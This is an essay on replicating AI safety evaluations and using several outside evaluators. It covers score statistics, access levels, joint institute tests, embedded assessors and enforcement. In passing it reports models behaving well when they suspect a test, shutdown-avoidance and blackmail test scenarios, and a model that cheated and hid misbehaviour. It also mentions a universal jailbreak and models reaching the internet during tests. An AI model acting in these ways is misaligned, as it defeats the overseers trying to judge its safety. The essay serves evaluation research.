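Reproduction takes little work because it doesn't require the model, and it catches simple errors. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that an unnamed "Model E" got worse at hacking tasks when testers made its output more random, while "Model F" was barely affected. A shorter account of the same work, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the two models. The full report is consistent about which model got worse, so the shorter account is probably wrong, and anyone with the raw data could quickly check.

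A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an AI agent that reruns published research. Faraday failed to replicate several papers whose results its developers had good reason to trust, so the developers don't treat its failures as evidence against the papers.

A different method can reveal what the first test missed. OpenAI's o3 and o1 models scored the same on the easier format of a virology test, but o3 did clearly better when SecureBio used a harder format. However, disagreement between methods is often hard to interpret. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines tests of harmful output that all take their categories of harm from major AI providers' usage policies. The tests use different prompts, grading models, scoring instructions and thresholds, so a gap between two scores may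 come from the procedure rather than the model.

### When two scores differ

Suppose one team sees a model solve 12 of 40 tasks (30%) and a second team sees it solve 20 of 40 (50%). The difference could matter a great deal if the developer treats 50% as a warning sign. But 40 tasks give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 45% for the first team and 35% to 65% for the second.

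A standard test asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap. If both teams were measuring the same success rate, the best estimate of it would be 32 out of 80, or 40%. The standard error of the difference between their scores would then be:

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.11

The observed gap of 20 percentage points is 1.83 times its standard error. If there were no true gap, chance would produce one at least this big about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). The results therefore neither clearly conflict nor clearly agree, since the data are consistent with a true gap of anything from roughly zero to 41 percentage points.

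If the true rates were 30% and 50%, each team would need about 93 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 40 tasks each, the chance would be about 45%. A developer could therefore commission a small replication, find no significant difference and announce that the second team had confirmed the first.

This calculation assumes that the teams drew separate samples of tasks. If they used the same 40, they can learn more by comparing the results task by task. Suppose the second team's run solved the same 12 tasks as the first, plus eight more. Eight changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, which suggests a real difference in set-up. If the second run instead solved 12 new tasks and failed four that the first had solved, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so chance would remain a reasonable explanation.

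### Why the same test gives different answers

Models usually choose their words partly at random. Seah and colleagues had two models attempt each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. The first model solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not all, and the second did the same on 45. Two careful teams that allowed one attempt per task could therefore disagree on roughly a quarter of the tasks.

The models that *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) used as graders sometimes changed their verdicts between identical runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. Providers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the calculations slightly. Hardware also affects scores. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) predicted that scores from two different chips would agree to within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases, but only 37% to 41% did.

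Evaluators can reduce this noise by repeating the test and averaging the scores. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the score from a single run typically differed by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale from the average of ten runs. Averaging nine runs reduced the difference to 0.9 points. Some of that improvement is automatic because the nine runs were among the ten, but a single run was clearly unreliable.

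Other problems get worse with time:

- The developer withdraws the model or updates it without changing its name. A second team that gets a lower score can't tell whether the first team was wrong or the developer has fixed the problem.
- The developer changes the safeguards around the model. A new filter can block a dangerous answer that the model itself would still give.
- The test material changes or leaks. A model that searches the live internet will find different pages next month. A later model may have seen the questions in training.

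Developers can make their evaluations easier to repeat. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could get comparable results.

A harder problem is that if a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, a second team that runs the same test will get the same falsely reassuring result. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

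Models that recognise a test don't always behave well because of it. *Propensities Please* (2026) put 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in invented situations where misbehaving would let them avoid a threat, such as being shut down. The models' written reasoning showed that they recognised the tests, but the researchers found no sign that any of them behaved well for that reason. Most either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved anyway. The tests were simple, and more capable models might hide such a motive better. Evaluators can reduce the risk of missing the same problems as each other by also using a different method, such as examining records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

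### What a second team needs

A proper replication requires six things, and the developer controls most of them when the model is private:

- The same model. The developer has to keep the tested version available after it releases a newer one.
- Equal access. If the first team had a version without safeguards and could read its reasoning, the second team needs the same.
- The test materials, including the tasks, answers, scoring instructions and working code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety tests and found that only 39% of their code collections ran without changes. Each team that repairs the code in its own way may end up running a slightly different test.
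- The elicitation details. The second team needs the exact prompts, tools, settings and limits on computing.
- A budget. Ten attempts at 79 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 2 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million, that is nearly $10,000 for one model on one test.
- Permission to publish, even when the new result contradicts the old one. Otherwise the developer can suppress the replication and continue to cite the original.

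Few organisations could replicate every evaluation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute that evaluators with limited resources should start by asking what decision a test will inform. By that standard, they should first replicate the tests that a developer uses to justify a release.

### Three levels of access

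"Equal access" is easier to check if evaluators describe access in the same way. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, with filters on or off, including from versions without safety training | Topics covered in training, details of safeguards, and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
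| AL2 | Train it further, change how it selects words, and see the probabilities it assigns to them | How it ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Examine and alter its internal workings | Its full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They think developers could already offer AL2. Evaluators have often had less time than even AL1 requires. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half the AL1 minimum.

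The levels help readers interpret a failed replication. Suppose a team with AL2 access trains a model further and uncovers a dangerous ability, and a team with AL1 access then finds nothing. The second result doesn't refute the first, because the second team couldn't use the method that revealed the ability. But the levels cover how long an evaluator has the model, not how long the developer must keep that version for other evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recognise elsewhere in the paper that stable access is important for replication.

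### Researchers nobody invited

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can try to repeat a test without a contract, but doing so may break the developer's rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. The developers' terms of service prohibited much safety testing, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued.

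A safe harbour would be a promise not to punish people who test a model in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Many companies already make this promise to people who look for security holes in ordinary software. Those people also have accepted rules for reporting flaws and some protection from prosecution by the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for similar protection for AI research.

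Safe harbours are particularly useful for replication because the developer doesn't choose who does it. But they can't replace access granted by the developer, because a protected researcher still gets only the public model with its current safeguards, and many of the tests that matter most for a release decision use unreleased versions.

### Proving which model a team tested

Both teams need to know that they tested the same model. A developer can publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file that contains the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so two teams could compare hashes without seeing the weights. But an evaluator who uses an API can't tell whether the API is running the model with the published hash.

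Two technologies could close this gap. A secure enclave can produce a signed record of the software and weights it is running. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that an answer came from the model with a given hash, without revealing anything else. Charnock and colleagues discuss both as ways to give evaluators deeper access without exposing secrets, but caution that the tools need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

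An easier check is to save the model's answers to a few hundred harmless prompts, then run the same prompts again before the second evaluation. If the answers differ by more than the usual random variation, something has changed. This would detect a replaced model but could miss a small update that affects only dangerous requests. A complete record also has to cover the filters, hidden instructions and settings around the model, since these can change while the weights stay the same.

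### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have done some of the most systematic work on whether different teams get the same results. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The teams shared their code and records and found that they had extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

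The UK, Singapore and US teams got different scores on a reading test because each chose how much help to give the model, not because any of them made a mistake. With basic instructions, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's test and 77.5 in Singapore's. It scored 82.7 in the US test, where the team had it reason step by step and spent more time improving the prompts.

A second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models followed safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as the exercise's leaders.

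The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, moved on to AI agents. For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the European AI Office first ran the same baseline to make sure their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. Changing the prompts had no significant effect this time, and doubling the token limit helped little. Evaluators evidently can't assume that a detail that changed one result will change another, or that they can leave a detail out of the report because it made no difference.

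The other part of the exercise used about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. UK AISI reports that one grader disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the AI graders were too lenient. Two teams that used the same lenient grader could therefore agree on a wrong result.

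These exercises are good evidence about methods, but they didn't replicate any developer's claim that a model was safe. The institutes chose familiar public tests and acknowledged that two of the three in the first exercise were probably too easy for current models. They also shared code and talked weekly, which helps find the cause of a discrepancy but makes the teams less independent.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

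In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results.

OpenAI found that both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

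The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic most resembles replication with a different method. OpenAI had already found that its reasoning models did well on safety tests, and it described Anthropic's similar result as "external validation". The agreement is useful because Anthropic wrote its own tests and, as a competitor, had little reason to favor OpenAI.

The comparisons between companies are weaker. For one test, people had searched for prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts against Claude. A high score showed that Claude resisted attacks designed for other models, but attacks designed for Claude might still succeed. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, and Anthropic's researchers, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, called the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature."

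### Reruns of published tests

Independent reruns of published safety evaluations seem to be rare, and no register tracks them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting technique for ethical reasoning, includes one. It reused two scenarios that Anthropic had published in 2025, in which a model working with company email has an opportunity to blackmail an executive or take part in corporate espionage. It kept the same instructions and tools, but the models it tested neither blackmailed the executive nor took part in espionage.

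This could mean that the newer models behave better, that they learned from the published scenarios during training, or that they recognised a well-known test. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios. Running the old scenarios on the original models would also help, if the developers still offered those models. The rerun also miscounted some refusals as hedging, because its prompting technique made answers longer and a length limit cut those refusals off partway.

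A larger project, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), repeated incidents instead of tests, making 108 attempts to recreate reported cases of AI agents causing harm. Five models reproduced the harm in 57 of these. For the other 51, AI agents read the records and judged whether the failure came from the model or the replication. The researchers then tried again with older and weaker models or a corrected set-up. This reproduced the harm in another 39, for a total of 96 (89%).

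That figure is evidence that most of the reported harms were possible, but it doesn't measure how likely they were, because the researchers kept adjusting the attempts that failed and not the ones that succeeded. The 12 remaining failures mostly came from reports that described the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the second team had to guess the rest.

### What developers have promised

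Developers have made few commitments to let others repeat their evaluations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including replication by third parties:

| Company | Score for third-party replication of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% |
| OpenAI, Amazon | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% |
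| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | 0% |

Even the highest scorers left outside involvement to their own discretion. All 12 companies scored 0% on a related criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The ratings cover what companies wrote, so a company could do better or worse in practice. The raters work for SaferAI, whose main funder has invested in Anthropic. However, they published quotations and reasons for every score, so readers can check whether Anthropic deserved first place.

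To discourage developers from relying on weak evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, sort safety claims into three tiers. A claim would count as fully supported if its authors published everything needed to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine the material, and the claim would have strong but qualified support. If nobody outside could see the material, the authors could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

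Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, to show how far current practice falls short. They consider its disclosure the most cooperative so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations evaluated the model. But outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted important sections and relied heavily on its own methods.

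The proposal has two weaknesses. Developers make most of their safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. A claim could also reach the second tier without anyone rerunning the test.

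## Using several evaluators

A second team that repeats a test checks one result, while a developer that brings in several evaluators with different skills may also learn about problems the first evaluator never thought to look for. How much it learns depends on how different the evaluators are. The public benefits only if the developer can't choose which verdicts to release.

### What another evaluator adds

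No evaluator is expert in every risk. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. SecureBio covered biology, METR covered automated AI research and sabotage, and Apollo Research covered deception, while British and American government institutes tested cyber, biological and chemical risks. One of the nine was a team from Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so having many testers doesn't guarantee that all of them are independent.

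Even evaluators who specialize in the same risk will try different tests. After exchanging tests with OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic said in remarks quoted by VentureBeat that there are too many ways to design a test scenario for one research team to explore alone.

Using several evaluators also checks each one's judgment. Much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic in the autumn had more than one plausible interpretation. A second evaluator with the same access could have told readers whether it reached the same conclusions, even if Anthropic had redacted the evidence from both reports.

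Two evaluators can estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses in a developer's monitoring and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the weaknesses the first one found, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses, so there are probably about 30. Together they have found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both evaluators tend to find the same easy weaknesses.

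A developer with only one evaluator can end the relationship after a harsh report and call it a routine change. If a developer with four evaluators drops one, the other three can still comment, and readers can see which one is gone.

### Shared blind spots

If each evaluator misses a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, three evaluators will all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

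Now suppose that half of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause, such as a tool that they all use. The shared cause hides the problem from everyone 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, each evaluator misses it independently with probability q. To keep each one's total at 30%:

0.15 + 0.85q = 0.30, so q ≈ 0.176

The chance that all three miss the problem is then:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³ ≈ 0.155

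| Number of evaluators | All miss it, with independent misses | All miss it, with half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% |

With shared causes, the second evaluator helps a good deal and the rest hardly at all. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows how often real evaluators miss problems or how much their misses overlap. But there are several likely shared causes:

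- Funders. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Coefficient also funded Apollo. A funder can create a shared blind spot without wanting a mild verdict. If it mainly supports work on AI that escapes human control, its grantees may all neglect fraud.
- Staff. People who learned to test models at the same few companies tend to look for the same problems.
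- Software. In May 2026, Anthropic gave its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* explains that one AI model puts the model under test through scripted scenarios and another grades the transcripts. Evaluators who use the same grading model will inherit its mistakes. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so an outsider who runs it on Claude may largely repeat Anthropic's own test.
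- Threat models, or ideas about what could go wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had named four areas for outside assessors to work on. If they all keep to those areas, they could all miss a danger that lies elsewhere.
- Access limits. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's internal messages on Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A problem that employees discuss only there is hidden from all of them.

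The model itself can also lead several evaluators to the same wrong result, if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the company's findings on each model it has tested, reports that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any earlier model.

Choosing less similar evaluators therefore helps more than adding similar ones. If half of each evaluator's misses are shared, adding evaluators cannot bring the chance that they all miss the problem below 15%. With three evaluators, reducing the shared part from half to a fifth would lower that chance from 15.5% to about 7.6%. A developer could combine an embedded team, a government institute and academics who test the public model, since these groups differ in funding and access.

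### Publishing the best verdict

Using several evaluators can make the public record worse if the developer controls what they publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. The same control would let a developer with less innocent motives publish only the most favorable verdict.

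Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If a developer commissions three and publishes only the most favourable report, it gets a clearance unless all three raise the alarm:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The public would have been better off with a single evaluator that always published. The next table also assumes that each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting that a safe model is dangerous, and that all errors are independent.

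| What counts as a clearance | An unsafe model gets one | A safe model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator clears the model | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three clears it, and the developer publishes that report | 66% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three clear it | 22% | 3% |
| All three clear it | 2.7% | 27% |

The same three evaluators could wrongly clear an unsafe model 66% of the time or 2.7% of the time, depending on which reports readers see and how they combine them. If half of the wrong clearances had a shared cause, the two figures would be closer together, at about 52% and 15.5%.

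Requiring all three to agree would hold up more than a quarter of safe models. But readers don't have to apply any of these rules mechanically. If they can see all three reports, they can ask why one evaluator disagrees.

To prevent this kind of selection, developers would have to announce every engagement in advance and let evaluators publish every result. Readers would need the announcements to notice when a report is missing, and the reports to learn what each evaluator found.

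The developer has to announce its evaluators before they see the model. Otherwise, it could let five evaluators try the model for a day and announce only the three that seemed unconcerned. The public record should also include work that an evaluator declined or stopped early. Anthropic announced METR's embedded team after METR had already worked there for two months. If the work had ended before the announcement, the public might never have heard about it.

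Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* in November, about three weeks before the pilot was due to start, and promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Advance notice doesn't stop a developer from choosing lenient evaluators, so some proposals have a third party assign them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release. If one body did all the testing, developers could no longer choose their evaluator, but the body's blind spots would affect the testing of every company's models.

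### Who evaluates whom in late 2026

| Developer | Outside evaluators | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (embedded), SecureBio and Accenture, with early talks with Hugging Face and others | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (embedded); UK AISI and Irregular on cybersecurity | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | METR; the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | August 2026 |
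| Meta | METR and Apollo Research | May 2026 |
| xAI | Evaluators it did not name | Late 2025 |
| Z.ai | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Late 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No partners named; METR has tested their public models | 2025–2026 |

Anthropic has given one team, METR, broad access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that METR's six people have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them like colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions in categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

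SecureBio's biological work complements METR's. Accenture could provide more of a second opinion, because its work for Anthropic includes alignment assessments, which test whether models act against their developers' intentions. But Accenture and Anthropic are also investing alongside each other, so Accenture has more to lose than METR if the relationship sours.

OpenAI has instead divided the work among four assessors. It describes the programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Mowshowitz quotes the details:

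- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful answers. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let it test the company's monitoring.
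- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire's analysis is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer.

All four work on alignment and monitoring, but OpenAI has only one evaluator for most questions. The evaluators' assignments overlap in two places. Apollo and Transluce will both study how well tests reveal bad behaviour, and Apollo and METR will both examine whether OpenAI would detect it.

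Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to independent evaluation. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI's assessors have much narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce warned that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

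METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Google DeepMind and Meta as well, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) also announced a Google DeepMind trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments.

There is less public information about xAI and the Chinese developers, and it is older. In 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had more than five weeks with a model version without safety training. That was generous, but readers can't judge the testers' independence without their names. Z.ai said its evaluator had tested for scheming and hacking ability, with no limit on the number of requests.

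METR appears in the table more often than any other evaluator. Working with four leading developers makes it less dependent on any one of them, but a weakness in its methods could affect evaluations of all four.

### When evaluators reach different conclusions

Direct contradictions between evaluators are hard to find, partly because evaluators rarely test the same claim. In June 2026, for example, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often and noted that it sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Thirteen days later, Apollo Research reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

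Both findings could be right. A model can cheat on programming tasks without secretly working against its developer, and Apollo's conclusion was only relative to other models. METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. It warned that if future models seemed to behave much better, they might have learned to avoid detection. The two evaluators published separately, so readers had to work out how the findings fitted together.

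UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a way to get past its safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. OpenAI could have settled the matter by giving UK AISI the final version and enough time to try again.

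An evaluator may also decide not to give a verdict. Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its public summary gives no reason. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the model the following month. A reader who saw only METR's review would not know that Apollo had looked at the model and declined to formally assess it.

OpenAI handled disagreement better in 2025, when outside experts reviewed its safety tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It publicly disclosed which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Evaluators who disagree with each other could similarly publish the points in dispute, the evidence for each position and a test that might settle the question.

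### What extra evaluators cost

Skilled people are the scarcest resource. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, based on the staffing Bot Mutiny reported. Three evaluators doing the same work would need more than 80 and would occupy three times as many Anthropic employees. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and argues that this is far too few to oversee a company with thousands of employees. Money may be less of a constraint, at least for METR, which says it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

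Each new evaluator is also another organisation that could leak secrets. If each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, four would have about an 8% chance of at least one. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In the first, attackers stole a key for accessing public models, and in the second, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

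A further danger is that a model being tested for hacking ability may attack systems outside the test. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during tests run by UK AISI and Irregular. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, while Irregular had meant to isolate its tests. Keeping tests in-house doesn't remove this danger, since the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own testing. But fewer test sites are easier to secure, and evaluators can work on the developer's premises and equipment, as Transluce will.

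Repeating an evaluation is sometimes wasteful. To evaluate gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, which took computing resources that few outsiders have. It asked experts to review the methods and results instead of repeating the work. A review is much cheaper than a second evaluation, but the reviewers depend on the developer's data and can miss whatever the developer's experiments missed.

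How long several evaluators delay a release depends largely on scheduling. If three evaluators each need 20 business days with a model, they would take 12 weeks one after another but four weeks if they worked at the same time. The developer would have to provide enough capacity for all three, which developers haven't always done. Embedded evaluators can start during training, so much of their work need not delay a release. A developer can save more time by having several evaluators test only the claims on which the release depends, and having one specialist test each of the others.

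## Enforcement through contracts, accreditation and liability

A developer could promise three evaluators four weeks each with a new model, then cut them off after two. If no law requires the access, somebody else has to make the developer keep its word. Evaluators can break their own rules too, for example by hiding a conflict of interest. Seven tools might help:

| Tool | Who can use it | Penalty | Why it may fail |
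|---|---|---|---|
| Suing for breach of contract | The evaluator or the developer | Damages, or an order to perform | The model may be obsolete before a court decides |
| Refusing to work | Evaluators | The developer has no outside evaluation to cite | Another evaluator may accept the terms |
| Public checklists | Readers, journalists and watchdogs | Bad publicity | Evaluators answer the questions themselves |
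| Withdrawing accreditation | An accrediting body | The evaluator loses work that requires it | Developers may hire the evaluator anyway |
| Peer inspection | Other evaluators | A critical report | Inspectors may go easy on colleagues |
| Conditions on insurance, investment or purchases | Insurers, investors and large customers | Higher premiums, or lost funding and sales | They mostly care about their own losses |
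| Liability for false assurance | People who relied on a report | Damages | Evaluators issue disclaimers and may be unable to pay |

Accreditation, inspection and liability for false assurance mainly punish evaluators, so they do little when the developer is the one that broke the agreement.

### Suing or walking away

Public promises are the hardest to enforce. An evaluator that no company invited would probably have no grounds to sue under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the pledge on outside evaluators that Anthropic signed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

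A signed contract is better, but courts usually award damages for financial loss, which excludes the public's loss of a warning, and an unpaid evaluator may have lost little except staff time. The evaluator and developer could instead agree in advance on a payment for each day the developer withholds access, although courts may refuse to enforce a sum they consider excessive. A payment of $50,000 a day would also do little to deter a developer that expected to earn $20 million a day from the model.

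Some terms are hard to enforce because they depend on motive. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. To prove a breach, Apollo would have to show that OpenAI had no other reason, and OpenAI could nearly always point to a confidential detail.

An evaluator can also respond to a refusal of access in its report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. If a developer claimed that its monitoring covered every internal use of a model but withheld the logs, the auditor would treat the claim as unsupported and explain why. The auditor can therefore withhold a favourable verdict without a lawsuit, provided the contract lets it describe the refusal.

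Refusing to work is quicker still, but one evaluator's refusal is a weak threat. If a developer approaches five evaluators and each has an independent 30% chance of accepting poor terms, at least one will accept about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to find an evaluator who accepts poor terms, and Brundage and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends a baseline for drafting them. Commercial evaluators might need legal advice before jointly refusing work, because competition law can restrict such agreements. Refusal also leaves the public without a report.

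### Checklists, accreditation and inspection

A checklist works better when someone other than the evaluator reads it critically. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for watchdogs that would check reports against AEF-1 and publish their findings at least quarterly. They would also measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Bak-Coleman found relevant past jobs on assessors' own websites, so outsiders can catch some omissions, but they are much less likely to discover a private job offer.

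Accreditation would make the penalty for misconduct clearer. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity and alignment. An organisation could earn accreditation through its certified staff and its quality control system. People without certificates could still do limited technical work, and academics could train as auditors to ease the shortage of experts.

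Losing accreditation would hurt an evaluator only if customers or governments required it. In a field this small, the accrediting body might also hesitate to remove one of the few organisations that can run a particular test.

Cotra makes a more basic objection, that it is too early to talk of "auditing" when the science of loss-of-control risk is so immature. A certificate in alignment evaluation could therefore make its holder seem more expert than anyone is. Accreditation could sensibly start with what examiners can already check, such as secure data handling, disclosure of conflicts and accurate records, and leave difficult scientific judgments until later.

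Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that sets standards, accredits auditors, and can fine them or withdraw their credentials. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To keep the body from serving one government or industry, several governments could appoint and remove its directors, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

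Until such a body exists, evaluators could inspect one another. Peer inspectors understand the work, but they have a reason to be lenient if the colleagues they inspect will later inspect them. They would also need the developer's permission to see confidential records, and a developer might refuse to admit a known critic. An evaluator can avoid such a refusal by naming its inspector in its original contract with the developer.

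### Insurers, investors and customers

Insurers have a reason to want accurate evaluations, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude harm caused by AI from general policies, while others sell specialised cover. A hospital whose ordinary policy pays for mistakes by its AI system has little reason to ask whether anyone audited the model. If the policy excludes those mistakes, the hospital has to buy separate cover, and the insurer can insist on an audit first. Exclusions often need government approval, so Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to approve them.

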